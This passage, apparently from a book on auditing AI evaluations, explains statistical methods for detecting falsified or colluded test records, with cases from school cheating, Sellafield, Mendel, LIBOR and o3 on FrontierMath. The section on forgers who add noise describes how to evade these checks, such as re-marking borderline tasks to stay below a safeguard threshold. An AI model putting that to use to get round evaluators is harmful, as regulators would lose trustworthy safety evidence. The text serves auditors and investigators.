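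When the researchers altered real answer sheets, changing three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught the change only 4 per cent of the time. When they changed six answers for half the class, it caught somewhat under 60 per cent of cases if the answers were consecutive and 34 per cent if they were scattered. When they simulated a good teacher who helped half the class answer six more questions correctly, it wrongly flagged the teacher 2 per cent of the time.

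### The retest

In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions. A few weeks after the regular test, more than 100 classes took a second test under conditions that prevented cheating. The researchers had chosen the groups in advance. Gains are measured from spring 2001, in the test's standard score units.

| Group | Reading gain, regular test | Reading gain, retest | Maths gain, regular test | Maths gain, retest |
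|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Classes with exceptional gains tend to lose some of them on any second test, because luck helped some of those classes the first time. The classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns provide a check on that explanation. They also had exceptional first scores, yet they kept nearly all of their gains, while the classes suspected of cheating lost more than half of theirs in reading and about a third in maths. The answer patterns had separated good teaching from cheating before anyone saw the retest results. The groups were small, with 17 classes in the apparently well-taught group, but the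 difference is large.

The school system used the results to begin disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff. The statistics alone could not have identified these people, and Jacob and Levitt could not tell whether a teacher had altered the sheets, read out the answers or shown the class the questions in advance. There were hints of coordination in some schools. In their regressions, a rise of ten percentage points in cheating among a school's other classes on the same subject was associated with a rise of 1.3 to 1.7 points in a class's own likelihood of cheating, compared with an average of 1.1 per cent. They suggest that a principal, counsellor or test coordinator may sometimes have been responsible, but teachers under the same pressure who each decided to cheat alone could produce the same pattern.

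AI developers have far less data to compare than 40,000 classes. A single company with a dozen evaluations could not estimate well enough how the signs are normally related. A regulator that collected item-level results from many developers and many models could apply the same reasoning, looking for pairs of signs that seldom occur together in honest records.

### Copied measurements at Sellafield

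At Sellafield in northern England, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made fuel pellets from uranium and plutonium oxides for foreign power stations. A laser device measured the diameter of every pellet. The customer had asked for an extra check, so workers remeasured about 5 per cent of the accepted pellets by hand and typed the results into a spreadsheet, according to POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing for the UK Parliament. They took about 600 measurements on 200 pellets from each lot of a few thousand.

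On 20 August 1999 a member of the quality control team noticed that the figures for successive lots resembled each other. The team member was a contractor from an employment agency, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. The contractor told the quality control managers, and plant management heard five days later. On 3 September one process worker admitted falsifying data, and another said he had known about it. BNFL told the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the safety regulator, on 10 September, the same day the *Independent* newspaper told the company it planned to publish the story.

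Workers had copied measurements from earlier spreadsheets into new ones. The Inspectorate reported in February 2000 that four of the plant's five shifts had been involved with the data to varying extents. BNFL dismissed four process workers according to POST, or five according to Greenpeace. The chief executive also left, and the minister said this was by mutual agreement.

The known extent of the falsification kept growing. The Independent reported that BNFL first counted 11 falsified lots, in fuel that had not yet left for Japan, and then 22. Attention then turned to fuel already in Japan. In November the Inspectorate told the Japanese authorities about one lot, P783, and in December BNFL disclosed more duplicated data. A company spokesman told edie, an environmental news service, that some data sets were duplicated but denied that this was another case of falsification. By 16 December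 the Inspectorate had linked suspect data to four of the eight fuel assemblies in Japan.

On the advice of government medical statisticians, the Inspectorate had statistically analysed all 392 lots intended for the Takahama power station. The analysis confirmed that workers had reused data, but it missed lot P814. Green Action's *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) quotes the Inspectorate's explanation that someone had copied a large section of one spreadsheet "to a different location in the other", which the procedure could not detect. The Inspectorate maintained that this did not invalidate its analysis. That is fair for the duplicates it found, but a clean result for the other lots meant only that nobody had copied their data in the ways the procedure looked for.

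Green Action, a Kyoto group, campaigned against the use of the fuel, but its complaint about the method was sound. It also describes a different check by Kansai Electric, the Japanese customer, which compared the workers' measurements with the laser's measurements of the whole lot. The two should have followed the same distribution, because the workers' samples were supposed to be random. Kansai identified 16 lots with especially large differences. By Green Action's account, Kansai explained that workers had turned out-of-specification pellets by 90 degrees to find an acceptable reading. A search for duplicates would miss such readings unless they happened to repeat earlier ones.

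The figures did not show why the workers had falsified the records. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the Inspectorate as concluding that it could not establish a motive, but that the tedium of the job, the awkward design of the plant and the ease of manipulating the computer records had contributed. Green Action suspected the underlying cause was that the plant could not reliably make pellets to the required size and managers had reason to hide this, but the Inspectorate did not reach that conclusion.

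The duplicates also could not show whether four shifts had a common plan. The second worker's statement is evidence that at least one colleague knew and kept quiet. But bored workers on different shifts could each have discovered that copying was quicker, perhaps after seeing an old sheet left open on the computer. In an earlier case involving German fuel, a computer error destroyed the data, and the next shift copied previous measurements to replace it. Those workers may not have thought they were hiding a bad pellet, but they still produced a false record.

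The Inspectorate considered the fuel safe because the laser had already checked every pellet. Green Action disputed this, saying that seven lots had passed the laser check and then failed the manual sample. Kansai noted that the plant's manual called the workers' check an "additional inspection" and thought the wording could mislead. People who regard a check as redundant have less reason to do it honestly. If an AI developer requires staff to grade transcripts after a script has already decided the score, it should look for the same kind of copying.

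### Why honest AI records agree

AI evaluation records can agree for more innocent reasons than records of school tests or fuel pellets, because teams that have never met often use the same software. If a popular harness stops any command after 60 seconds, two laboratories will both record failures on the tasks that need longer. The same prompt can mislead the model in the same way at both laboratories, and a common report template will put the same sentences in both reports. If both teams use one grading model with identical instructions and settings that remove randomness, they may share all of its errors, not just 12 out of 20.

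Using different grading models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed.

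Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025. Using a measure of similarity that adjusts for how often two accurate models must agree, they found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as judge tends to favour models similar to itself. A developer that grades its own model with a closely related one may therefore get an inflated score without anyone intending it, and a second judge from the same family will probably confirm that score.

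Newer models have since surpassed those in both studies, and the correlations between today's models may be different. An investigator should therefore measure how often the specific graders under investigation make the same errors. Suppose two grading models each misgrade 50 of 500 transcripts, and 27 of those errors are shared. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share about 5. But if the same two models shared about 25 errors on earlier batches of similar difficulty, which nobody had a reason to falsify, chance could easily explain the 2 extra shared errors.

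These two models are also not independent checks. Even without collusion, more than 5 per cent of the transcripts are misgraded by both, compared with 1 per cent for independent graders with the same error rate.

### A shared tool or a shared plan

Suppose in the hacking test, the imaginary developer's grader marked four of the model's 23 passes as failures. An outside auditor, who was supposed to grade the transcripts separately, marked the same four as failures. If each had picked four of the 23 passes at random, the chance of a complete match would have been 1 in 8,855. Both say they followed the harness, which had flagged those four runs as disrupted by a network fault.

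The investigator can test this by running the registered harness on the stored transcripts. If it flags the same four, the tool accounts for the agreement. If it flags only one, the two people need to explain the other three. She can also check where else the flag appears. A real fault should have disrupted some failed tasks as well as passes, and affected other teams' runs from the same week. If the flag appears only on passes, and only in the run that decided whether the model needed extra safeguards, a random fault is hard to believe.

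Investigators can also compare the suspects with people who use the same tool but have no contact with them. If graders at an unconnected university share as many errors with the developer's grader as the auditor does, the auditor's agreement needs no special explanation. If they share far fewer, the investigator should ask what the auditor and the developer's grader had in common besides the software. The answer may still be innocent, such as a training session or a written guide to difficult cases.

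The order of events can provide evidence that the totals don't. For example, an append-only log may show that the auditor first recorded 23 passes, then changed four to failures an hour after she received the developer's table. She may have deferred to the developer's judgment, which would make her a poor check but not necessarily a conspirator. A message asking her to match the table before the release meeting would be much stronger evidence of collusion, and no index of agreement can substitute for it.

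A shared tool can explain why two teams' records contain the same errors, but it doesn't always rule out wrongdoing. An engineer who knows that a certain grading model overlooks successful attacks can recommend it to both teams. Each team then runs it honestly, and their errors match because they used the same model. The investigator has to find out who chose the tool, whether they had seen it fail, and whether they rejected a better one.

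<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the researcher supplied no pages for Wollack's omega, the generalised binomial test, Kim and colleagues (2025) or Goel and colleagues (2025), and none for newer work on correlated errors. Those passages rest on general knowledge and need checking against the papers; work from 2026 is missing. The Inspectorate's own report was also not supplied, so its findings come through POST, Nuclear Engineering International and Green Action. In the grader example, the brief's 9 per cent holds if each grader has a 40 per cent chance of error on each hard transcript; with both totals fixed at 20 the exact figure is about 2 per cent, and the text gives both. Jacob and Levitt's prose gives the within-school effect as ".016 percentage points", but their regression coefficients imply 1.3 to 1.7 points, which the text uses. -->

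## Testing whether results are too regular or sit just inside a limit

Colluders who know that copying leaves matching rows can instead agree on a target score and each write their own records to reach it. Those records won't share odd phrases or long strings of numbers, but their totals may vary less than expected by chance, or fall just inside a limit too often.

### Five teams and 600 passes

Under-dispersion means less variation between results than chance alone should produce. Suppose five teams each draw their own 200 tasks at random from a large pool, test the same model and report 120, 121, 120, 119 and 120 passes. The overall pass rate is 0.6, so the number of passes in a set of 200 should have a variance of 200 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48, or a standard deviation of about 7. More than a quarter of honest teams would get a result outside the range from 113 to 127.

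The chi-square statistic adds up the squared distances from the average and divides by the variance:

χ² = (0² + 1² + 0² + 1² + 0²) / 48 = 2/48 ≈ 0.042.

There are 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of teams, because the average came from the same five scores. Honest results would give a statistic of about 4 on average. The chance of a value of *x* or less is

1 − e^(−x/2) × (1 + x/2),

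which for 0.042 comes to about 2 in 10,000. Scientists normally worry about a large chi-square, which means that the data fit the theory badly. Here the fit is suspiciously good. Even so, a regulator who checked 5,000 honest groups of five would expect to find about one as regular as this.

### The same tasks, run five times

Now suppose that one team ran a single set of 200 tasks five times and got the same five scores. The calculation above would be wrong and could lead an investigator to accuse honest people.

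The figure of 48 includes the luck of the draw, since one team may get easier tasks than another. That luck disappears when the tasks stay the same. If the model solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the tasks succeed or fail independently, the variance between runs is

Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where *p̄* is the average probability over the *n* tasks. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the more the last term takes away. Suppose the model always solves 116 of the tasks, never solves 76, and solves each of the other eight half the time. It still averages 120 passes, but the variance is 8 × 0.25 = 2 instead of 48. Five honest runs would agree this closely about one time in ten.

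The difference is smaller when difficulty is spread more evenly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The choice of questions contributes 1/12 to the variance of each score and the model's inconsistency contributes 1/6, so repeated runs on the same questions have two thirds of the textbook variance.

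An auditor therefore needs the result of every task in every run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two ways of estimating the variance from five runs of 100 questions, where the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. An estimate from the five totals is about 500 times as variable as one from the individual answers, so a developer that keeps only the totals loses most of the evidence that could clear it of suspicion.

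The auditor also needs to know the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, because five runs at a very low temperature may be almost identical. Wang found that most of the noise in model comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, came from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.2, but from variation in the models' answers at 0.8.

Related questions cause the opposite error. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may get them all wrong, so genuine scores vary more than the simple formula predicts. Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. An investigator who used the simple formula there could mistake falsified scores for normal ones.

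### Mendel's peas

The best-known accusation of under-dispersion concerns Gregor Mendel, the monk who founded genetics by crossing pea plants. His theory predicts fixed ratios, such as three round seeds to every wrinkled one. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds among 7,324, and the theory predicts 5,493. The gap is about half a standard deviation, which is not unusual in a single experiment.

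In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher added up the chi-square statistics from all of Gregor Mendel's experiments. He got 41.6 on 84 degrees of freedom, about half the total expected by chance, and calculated the probability of a fit at least that close as 7 in 100,000. He concluded that someone had falsified most of the data "so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations", and suggested that an assistant might have deceived Mendel.

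Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and found even longer odds, about 2 in 100,000. But the odds depend on the test. When they treated the data as 84 small experiments and tested whether good and bad fits occurred as often as expected, the odds were about 4 in 1,000.

Mendel's defenders have proposed that he stopped counting when the ratio looked right, discarded plants he thought stray pollen had contaminated, or classified ambiguous peas as the type he expected. Pires and Branco suggest that he repeated the experiments that fitted worst and reported the better result. In their model, he repeats any experiment whose fit is among the worst 20 per cent that chance would produce. Data selected this way would fit at least as well as Mendel's about a third of the time.

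Mendel's own paper gives this idea mixed support. He mentions further experiments without giving most of their results, but when he repeated an experiment that had produced a ratio of 60 to 40, he reported both that ratio and the new one, 65 to 35. Earlier statisticians had concluded that someone adjusted the numbers rather than just leaving out bad results. Pires and Branco answer that their model reproduces the pattern behind that conclusion, though they don't claim that it describes what Mendel did. Fisher's arithmetic has held up for 90 years, but it hasn't settled who or what made the data so regular.

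Mendel's theory was correct, but a correct conclusion is not evidence that the data behind it are honest. Mendel could say that he worked before modern statistics, but an AI developer that reported only its better runs would not have that excuse.

### Scores that gather below the limit

A bunching test looks at where results fall, whereas under-dispersion concerns how much they differ from each other. Suppose a regulator has collected several hundred scores from the 40-task hacking test, on which a score of 20 requires extra safeguards. She fits a smooth curve to the scores well away from the limit, extends it through the range near the limit, and compares it with the scores developers reported there.

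| Score | Expected from the curve | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 15 | 14 |
| 18 | 16 | 17 |
| 19 | 16 | 33 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 21 | 16 | 11 |
| 22 | 15 | 16 |

There are 17 more scores of 19 than the curve predicts. If the curve is right, chance would produce 33 or more scores of 19 about once in 8,000 times. There are also 12 fewer scores of 20 and 5 fewer scores of 21 than predicted, a total shortfall of 17. This shortfall, called the missing mass, suggests that scores moved from one side of the limit to the other. An excess at 19 with no shortfall above it could mean that many developers built on the same base model. On a test of refusals, where developers want a high score, the excess would lie just above the pass mark and the shortfall just below it.

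The test's weak point is its curve of expected scores, because nobody knows exactly what honest scores would have looked like. In Gujarat, inspectors could remeasure the pollution and show that the cluster below the legal limit did not appear in the new readings.

A genuine excess can have several causes, some of them honest.

| What the team did | Where its scores fall | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
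| Re-marked as few passes as possible | At 19 | Whether the transcripts support the grades |
| Stopped adding tasks once the pass rate was low enough | Just below half, on varying numbers of tasks | The number of tasks in the original plan |
| Reran the test until the score fell below 20 | Spread over 19, 18, 17 and lower | The number of runs that the log shows starting |
| Trained the model until it scored below 20 | At 19 or a little lower | How the same model does on new tasks |

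The spread in the third row is due to chance. If the model has a 57.5 per cent chance of solving each task, its first score below 20 will be 19 about 42 per cent of the time, 18 about 27 per cent and 17 about 16 per cent. A tall spike at 19 alone therefore suggests re-marking, although a mixture of practices across many companies would make the difference harder to see.

Hiding the unwanted runs is falsification by omission, but stopping early is legitimate if the team wrote its stopping rule beforehand and its analysis accounts for it. Training the model until it passes may be what the limit was meant to encourage, since removing hacking ability makes the model safer. But if the training only taught the model to fail those 40 tasks, the regulator learns very little from the score, even though it is accurate.

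### Six releases are too few

A single developer rarely has enough results for a bunching test. Suppose one in ten honest scores would land on 18 or 19, and a dishonest developer doubles this to one in five. With six releases, an investigator who raises an alarm at three or more such scores would wrongly flag an honest developer 1.6 per cent of the time and catch the dishonest one only 10 per cent of the time. With 100 scores and an alarm at 17 or more, she would wrongly flag an honest developer about 2 per cent of the time and catch the dishonest one about 81 per cent of the time.

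To get 100 scores, an investigator would have to pool results from many developers, and these are comparable only if the tests and limits are the same. Developers also replace their tests as models improve. Where executives make the final decision by weighing all the evidence, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, there may be no sharp limit for scores to cluster near.

### Scores that the test could not have produced

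Some checks work on a single published number. A score on 40 tasks, each marked pass or fail, must be a multiple of 2.5 per cent. If a system card gives 58.3 per cent, either the number or the description of the test is wrong.

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported score is possible given the number of tasks. If a team reports that a model passed 58.3 per cent of 40 tasks, the investigator multiplies the two and gets 23.3 passes. The model can't have passed a fraction of a task, and 23 passes would be 57.5 per cent and 24 would be 60. She can then look for a description that fits the score. It would be right for 21 passes in 36 tasks, which would suggest that the team dropped four tasks, or for 70 passes in 120 attempts, which would suggest that the model had three tries at each task. Either may be innocent, but the team should have told readers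 about it.

scrutiny's *GRIM*, a guide to software for these checks, applies the test to percentages as well as averages. It can't be used on every score, because, as *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, points out, the underlying data must be whole numbers and the sample size must be known. Partial credit for half-finished attacks would break the first condition. The check also becomes useless as tests grow. With 1,000 tasks, every percentage to one decimal place is possible.

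Scores from the same test also limit each other. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 20 dangerous transcripts and 80 harmless ones, and reports that it catches 85 per cent of the dangerous ones and correctly passes 90 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes 17 + 72 = 89 correct decisions, so the overall accuracy must be 89 per cent, and a reported 93 per cent would be impossible. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) gives general methods for such checks. A related paper, *mlscorecheck* (2023), provides software for them and notes that earlier versions exposed systematic flaws affecting more than 100 papers on software that traces blood vessels in images of the eye. Flaws shared by so many papers look more like common bad practice in the field than collusion.

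### Digit tests and Benford's law

People who invent numbers tend to overuse some digits and avoid repeating others. In 500 honest response times recorded to the millisecond, each final digit should appear about 50 times, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 80 of the times end in 7, an investigator should find out why. The timer may be at fault, since some clocks advance in steps of several milliseconds. Percentage scores on 40 tasks can't be tested this way, because to one decimal place they always end in 0 or 5.

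Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in data that spread over several orders of magnitude, such as town populations. The share of numbers that begin with *d* is often close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 per cent for 1 and less than 5 per cent for 9. Fraud examiners use the law to check invoices and expense claims.

Benford's law doesn't apply to most evaluation results. If a company's models score between 60 and 95 per cent on a set of tests, every score begins with 6, 7, 8 or 9, but the law predicts those first digits only 22 per cent of the time, so an honest company would fail badly. Percentages, ratings from 1 to 5, times cut off at 60 seconds, and numbers that people assign, such as incident numbers, are all confined to a narrow range. Token counts from tasks of very different lengths might follow the law, but an investigator should confirm this on records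 she trusts before using it against anyone.

### LIBOR and the banks' quotes

Competition authorities use a related test, the variance screen, to look for collusion between companies. Rivals who agree on prices often change them less and keep them closer together than competitors would. The investigator divides the standard deviation of the prices by their average and compares the result with other periods or similar markets. If six AI developers' refusal rates used to differ by 20 percentage points and suddenly fall within one point of each other, a screen would flag them. The developers may have colluded, or they may all have trained on the same published questions. The rates may also be so close to 100 per cent that they have little room to differ.

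The most famous use of such screens was on LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate for trillions of dollars of loans and other contracts. Every day, 16 banks submitted sealed estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from other banks, and a trimmed average became the rate. In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* alleged that several banks were reporting lower rates than the cost of insuring their debts implied. *Libor manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012), first circulated in August 2008, examined the allegation.

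Two of the study's researchers later described the anomalies in *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* (Abrantes-Metz and Metz, 2012). The one-month dollar rate had barely moved for nearly a year, and the banks' individual quotes were almost unanimous. The rate may have been steady for an innocent reason, because the US central bank held its own rate at 5.25 per cent from mid-2006 until September 2007. The study's first version concluded that the evidence did not fit a material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate, though it found questionable patterns in the quotes.

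More direct evidence was available at the time. According to the New York Fed's *MarketSource Report* (2008), brokers and bank staff reported that many LIBOR banks were offering to pay up to a quarter of a percentage point more for funds than they had quoted for the same period that day. Comparing a bank's quotes with the rates it offered to pay doesn't require guessing how much honest quotes should vary.

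Barclays settled with British and US regulators for $453 million in June 2012 over manipulation of LIBOR between 2005 and 2009 (Abrantes-Metz and Sokol, 2012, *Lessons from LIBOR for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing*). Investigations across the industry found that some banks submitted low figures to look creditworthy and some submitted false ones to get a rate that suited them, according to AP's *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*.

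The screen is better suited to the first kind. A bank that fears looking weaker than its rivals will keep its quote close to theirs, so the quotes can end up nearly identical without any agreement. The second kind, in which traders ask submitters to change their quotes, could move them too little for a screen to pick up. McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal*, a textbook supplement, reproduces an exchange in which a trader asked for the highest possible rate, the submitter offered 5.37, and the trader settled for 5.36. Barclays pushed the rate down at some times and up at others, so its requests didn't necessarily make the quotes more alike, and investigators had to read the messages to find the requests.

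Even the messages did not secure lasting jury convictions. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) reports that the office's investigation of LIBOR and the equivalent euro rate led to nine convictions, two of them on guilty pleas. Courts have since overturned all seven jury convictions, the last five on 7 October 2026. The office considers the two guilty pleas safe.

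The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) gives the reason. A bank's borrowing cost was a matter of opinion, usually within a range, so a quote was false only if the submitter didn't genuinely hold that opinion. The judge at Tom Hayes's trial had wrongly told the jury that a quote influenced by a trader's interests could not be genuine. The court added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him. According to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed*, the commission found nothing to distinguish the other five cases.

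Abrantes-Metz and Metz warned that statistical analysis alone can never be final proof of illegal behaviour. The warning also applies to AI evaluations that depend on judgment. If graders at two companies always choose the lower of two defensible marks for a half-finished attack, a screen may reveal the pattern, but it can't establish what the graders believed or whether they had agreed to mark that way.

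### When the forger adds noise

These methods are all public, so a falsifier can use them to check his own work. Under-dispersion is the easiest to avoid. He can have a computer draw five random numbers with the right average and variance instead of writing 120 five times. He can pass GRIM by inventing a complete table of grades and calculating every percentage from it, and pass a digit test by generating the response times with software. These tests mostly catch people who were careless or in a hurry, or who altered a headline figure and forgot the subtotals.

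The gap above a limit is harder to disguise than the spike below it. Forgers can flatten the spike at 19 by spreading their false scores between 12 and 19, but scores of 20 and 21 will still be too rare. They could fill the gap only by reporting some of the scores they wanted to hide. However, an investigator needs many results to notice the gap.

Checking which tasks the model passed can also expose a forger who adds simple random noise. Wang found that models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose that, of the 40 hacking tasks, the model always solves 15, never solves 10 and solves the other 15 half the time. A forger who picks 19 passes at random will mark about eight of the easy tasks as failures and about five of the impossible ones as passes. Anyone who has seen a similar model attempt the tasks will find this strange. If two organisations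 invent noise separately, their records may also agree too little about which tasks are hard. To avoid this, they need to agree on how hard each task is, which takes more planning and creates more messages for an investigator to find.

A forger who starts from a real run can avoid even that problem. Suppose the model solved all 15 easy tasks and eight of the 15 it had an even chance of solving, for a score of 23. He re-marks four of those eight as failures, which lowers the score to 19. An honest run would score 19 or lower about 6 per cent of the time, so the false score looks like ordinary bad luck, and the record still shows every easy task solved and every impossible one failed. To catch him, an investigator would have to read the four transcripts or run the test again.

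<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the researcher supplied no pages on bunching tests, the limits of Benford's law, digit tests or falsifiers who add noise; those passages rest on general knowledge and calculation. The 2008 conclusion of Abrantes-Metz and colleagues that the evidence did not fit a material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate comes from memory of the working paper's abstract, and the US central bank's rate is also from general knowledge; both need checking. The regulators' own orders on LIBOR were not supplied. -->

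## Repeating evaluations independently

A forger who re-marks four borderline tasks leaves a score that looks like ordinary bad luck. An auditor can still catch him by rerunning the test with people and tools he doesn't control. A rerun can also expose a transcript someone wrote by hand or a test of a deliberately weakened model, even when the log is intact. But two honest teams rarely get the same score, so the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

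### The procedure

1. The developer locks its records by lodging their hashes outside the company, and only then does the auditor draw her sample. She draws it from the outside record of started runs, not from the developer's own list. A public lottery result published after the lock is a good source of random numbers, because neither side can predict it.
2. She confirms that the model is the one in the record. If she has the weights, she compares their hash with the registered one. If she has only an API (the connection through which customers' software uses a model), she can send the same few hundred prompts through her own access and through an ordinary customer's account, and check whether the answers differ more than two batches from one account would.
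3. She regrades the stored transcripts of the sampled runs. This costs little and exposes a re-marked pass at once, unless someone has edited the transcript too.
4. She reruns the tasks with the developer's harness and settings, and then with her own harness.
5. She compares the results against a difference that both sides wrote down before the rerun began.

Using both harnesses helps her find out why her score differs from the reported one. Suppose the imaginary developer reported 19 passes on its 40 hacking tasks. If its own harness gives about 19 again and hers gives 27, the record is probably accurate, but the developer's harness lowered the model's score. If the developer's harness now gives 27, the harness can't explain the difference, and she has to consider whether the record is wrong, the model is different or the gap is due to chance.

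### How many runs to repeat

If a fraction *f* of a large set of runs is false, an auditor who picks *n* of them at random will miss every false one with a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, she needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

*n* is 59 if 5 per cent of the runs are false, and 299 if 1 per cent are. Dividing 3 by *f* gives nearly the same answers.

In a small test she needs fewer runs, because she never picks the same one twice. With four false grades among 40, a sample of 21 is enough. She can shrink the sample further by considering which way the developer would want to cheat. Here the developer wants a low score, so any false grades will be among the 21 reported failures, and a random 11 of those give her a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one.

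She should base *f* on the smallest number of false runs that would change the decision. Finding no false runs in a sample of 59 is reassuring if dozens in a thousand would have to be altered to get the result below the limit, but it is of little use if four would be enough.

The 95 per cent figure holds only if insiders cannot influence which runs she repeats. It fails if they learn which runs she will pick, or persuade her to skip a few because "the server was down that day". She must also be able to recognise a false run when she repeats it. If she recognises only half of them, she needs to repeat 119 runs instead of 59 to have the same chance of catching a fraud in which 5 per cent of the runs are false.

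Falsification can be hard to recognize from reruns. If the record shows a failure on a task that the model solves in all ten of an evaluator's reruns, she has good reason to be suspicious. But a careful forger changes passes to failures on tasks that the model solves about half the time. The model will pass about half of her reruns of those tasks, just as it would if the recorded failures were genuine, so the original transcripts are better evidence than any number of new ones.

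### Comparing two success rates

Suppose the developer gave the model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks and reported 190 passes in 400 attempts, or 47.5 per cent. The auditor does the same and gets 230, or 57.5 per cent. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates, *n₁* and *n₂* the numbers of attempts, and *p* the rate for both sets combined, then

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here *p* is 420/800 = 0.525, the denominator is 0.0353, and *z* is 2.83. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 200 comparisons.

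With only one attempt at each task, the same rates would be 19 and 23 passes out of 40. Then *z* is 0.9, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. One rerun is therefore not enough to distinguish a true pass rate of 19 in 40 from one of 23 in 40, although the decision about safeguards depends on the difference.

Because both teams used the same 40 tasks, chance should separate their scores less than this formula allows, but that helps only a little when there is one attempt per task. If the model solves 15 of the tasks half the time and always gets the same result on the rest, as in the earlier example, an honest second run will beat an honest first run by four or more tasks about one time in ten. Running several attempts per task and comparing the results task by task is much more informative.

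Ruling out chance is also not enough, because different harnesses usually produce some real difference. The 95 per cent interval for the gap is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

which in this example runs from 3.1 to 16.9 percentage points. If the two sides had agreed that 5 points was normal, the auditor could say that the gap was real but not that it was abnormal. To exclude a 5-point difference with an observed gap of 10, each side would need about 760 attempts.

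They can base the agreed figure on evidence by first testing an older model that nobody has a reason to lie about. If the auditor's harness gives a score 6 points higher on the old model and 16 points higher on the new one, only the extra 10 points need explaining. The comparison is imperfect because a new model may benefit more from a good harness than an old one.

### Honest reasons for a gap

| Cause | What may have happened | How the auditor can check |
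|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer tested one version and sells a faster or cheaper one | Run both versions in the same harness |
| Harness | A time limit or a confusing prompt stopped the model from finishing | Run one version in both harnesses |
| Tool access | One team gave the model a debugger or a web browser | Add the missing tools and rerun |
| Compute budget | One team allowed longer reasoning or more attempts | Measure the score at several budgets |
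| Random variation | One team had a lucky run | Repeat the test several times |
| Corrected tasks | One team ran the test before somebody fixed faulty tasks | Compare scores on the unchanged tasks alone |

If a developer offers one of these explanations, the auditor can test it. If a larger compute budget caused the gap, giving the model that budget should close it. Refusing to supply the settings or version needed for the check doesn't prove the developer's guilt, but it leaves the explanation unverified.

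### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its unreleased model o3 had solved 25 per cent of them. Epoch published its own results for the released o3 on 18 April 2025, and the model did much worse, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, puts the new score at about 10 per cent and reports OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released model for speed.

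At least three entries in the table could apply. The released version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had let the December version use a lot of computation, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. OpenAI had also shown a lower score in December, close to the one Epoch later found, but the 25 per cent score got the attention. None of this suggests that anyone invented a result. However, outsiders had no access to the December model, so they couldn't check how much of the gap each cause explained.

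The test also had a problem with independence. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and that Epoch had not communicated this relationship clearly enough. The Decoder, a news site, reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch kept back a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

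With that separate set, an auditor can compare a model's scores on problems its developer has seen with its scores on equally hard problems the developer hasn't. If the model does far better on the first group, the auditor should suspect that it has learned the answers. Epoch AI has since revised the collection, which now has 338 problems, so anyone comparing an o3 score from 2025 with a new one has to allow for the revision. Epoch AI discloses OpenAI's funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to a subset of the problems on the benchmark's page.

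### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

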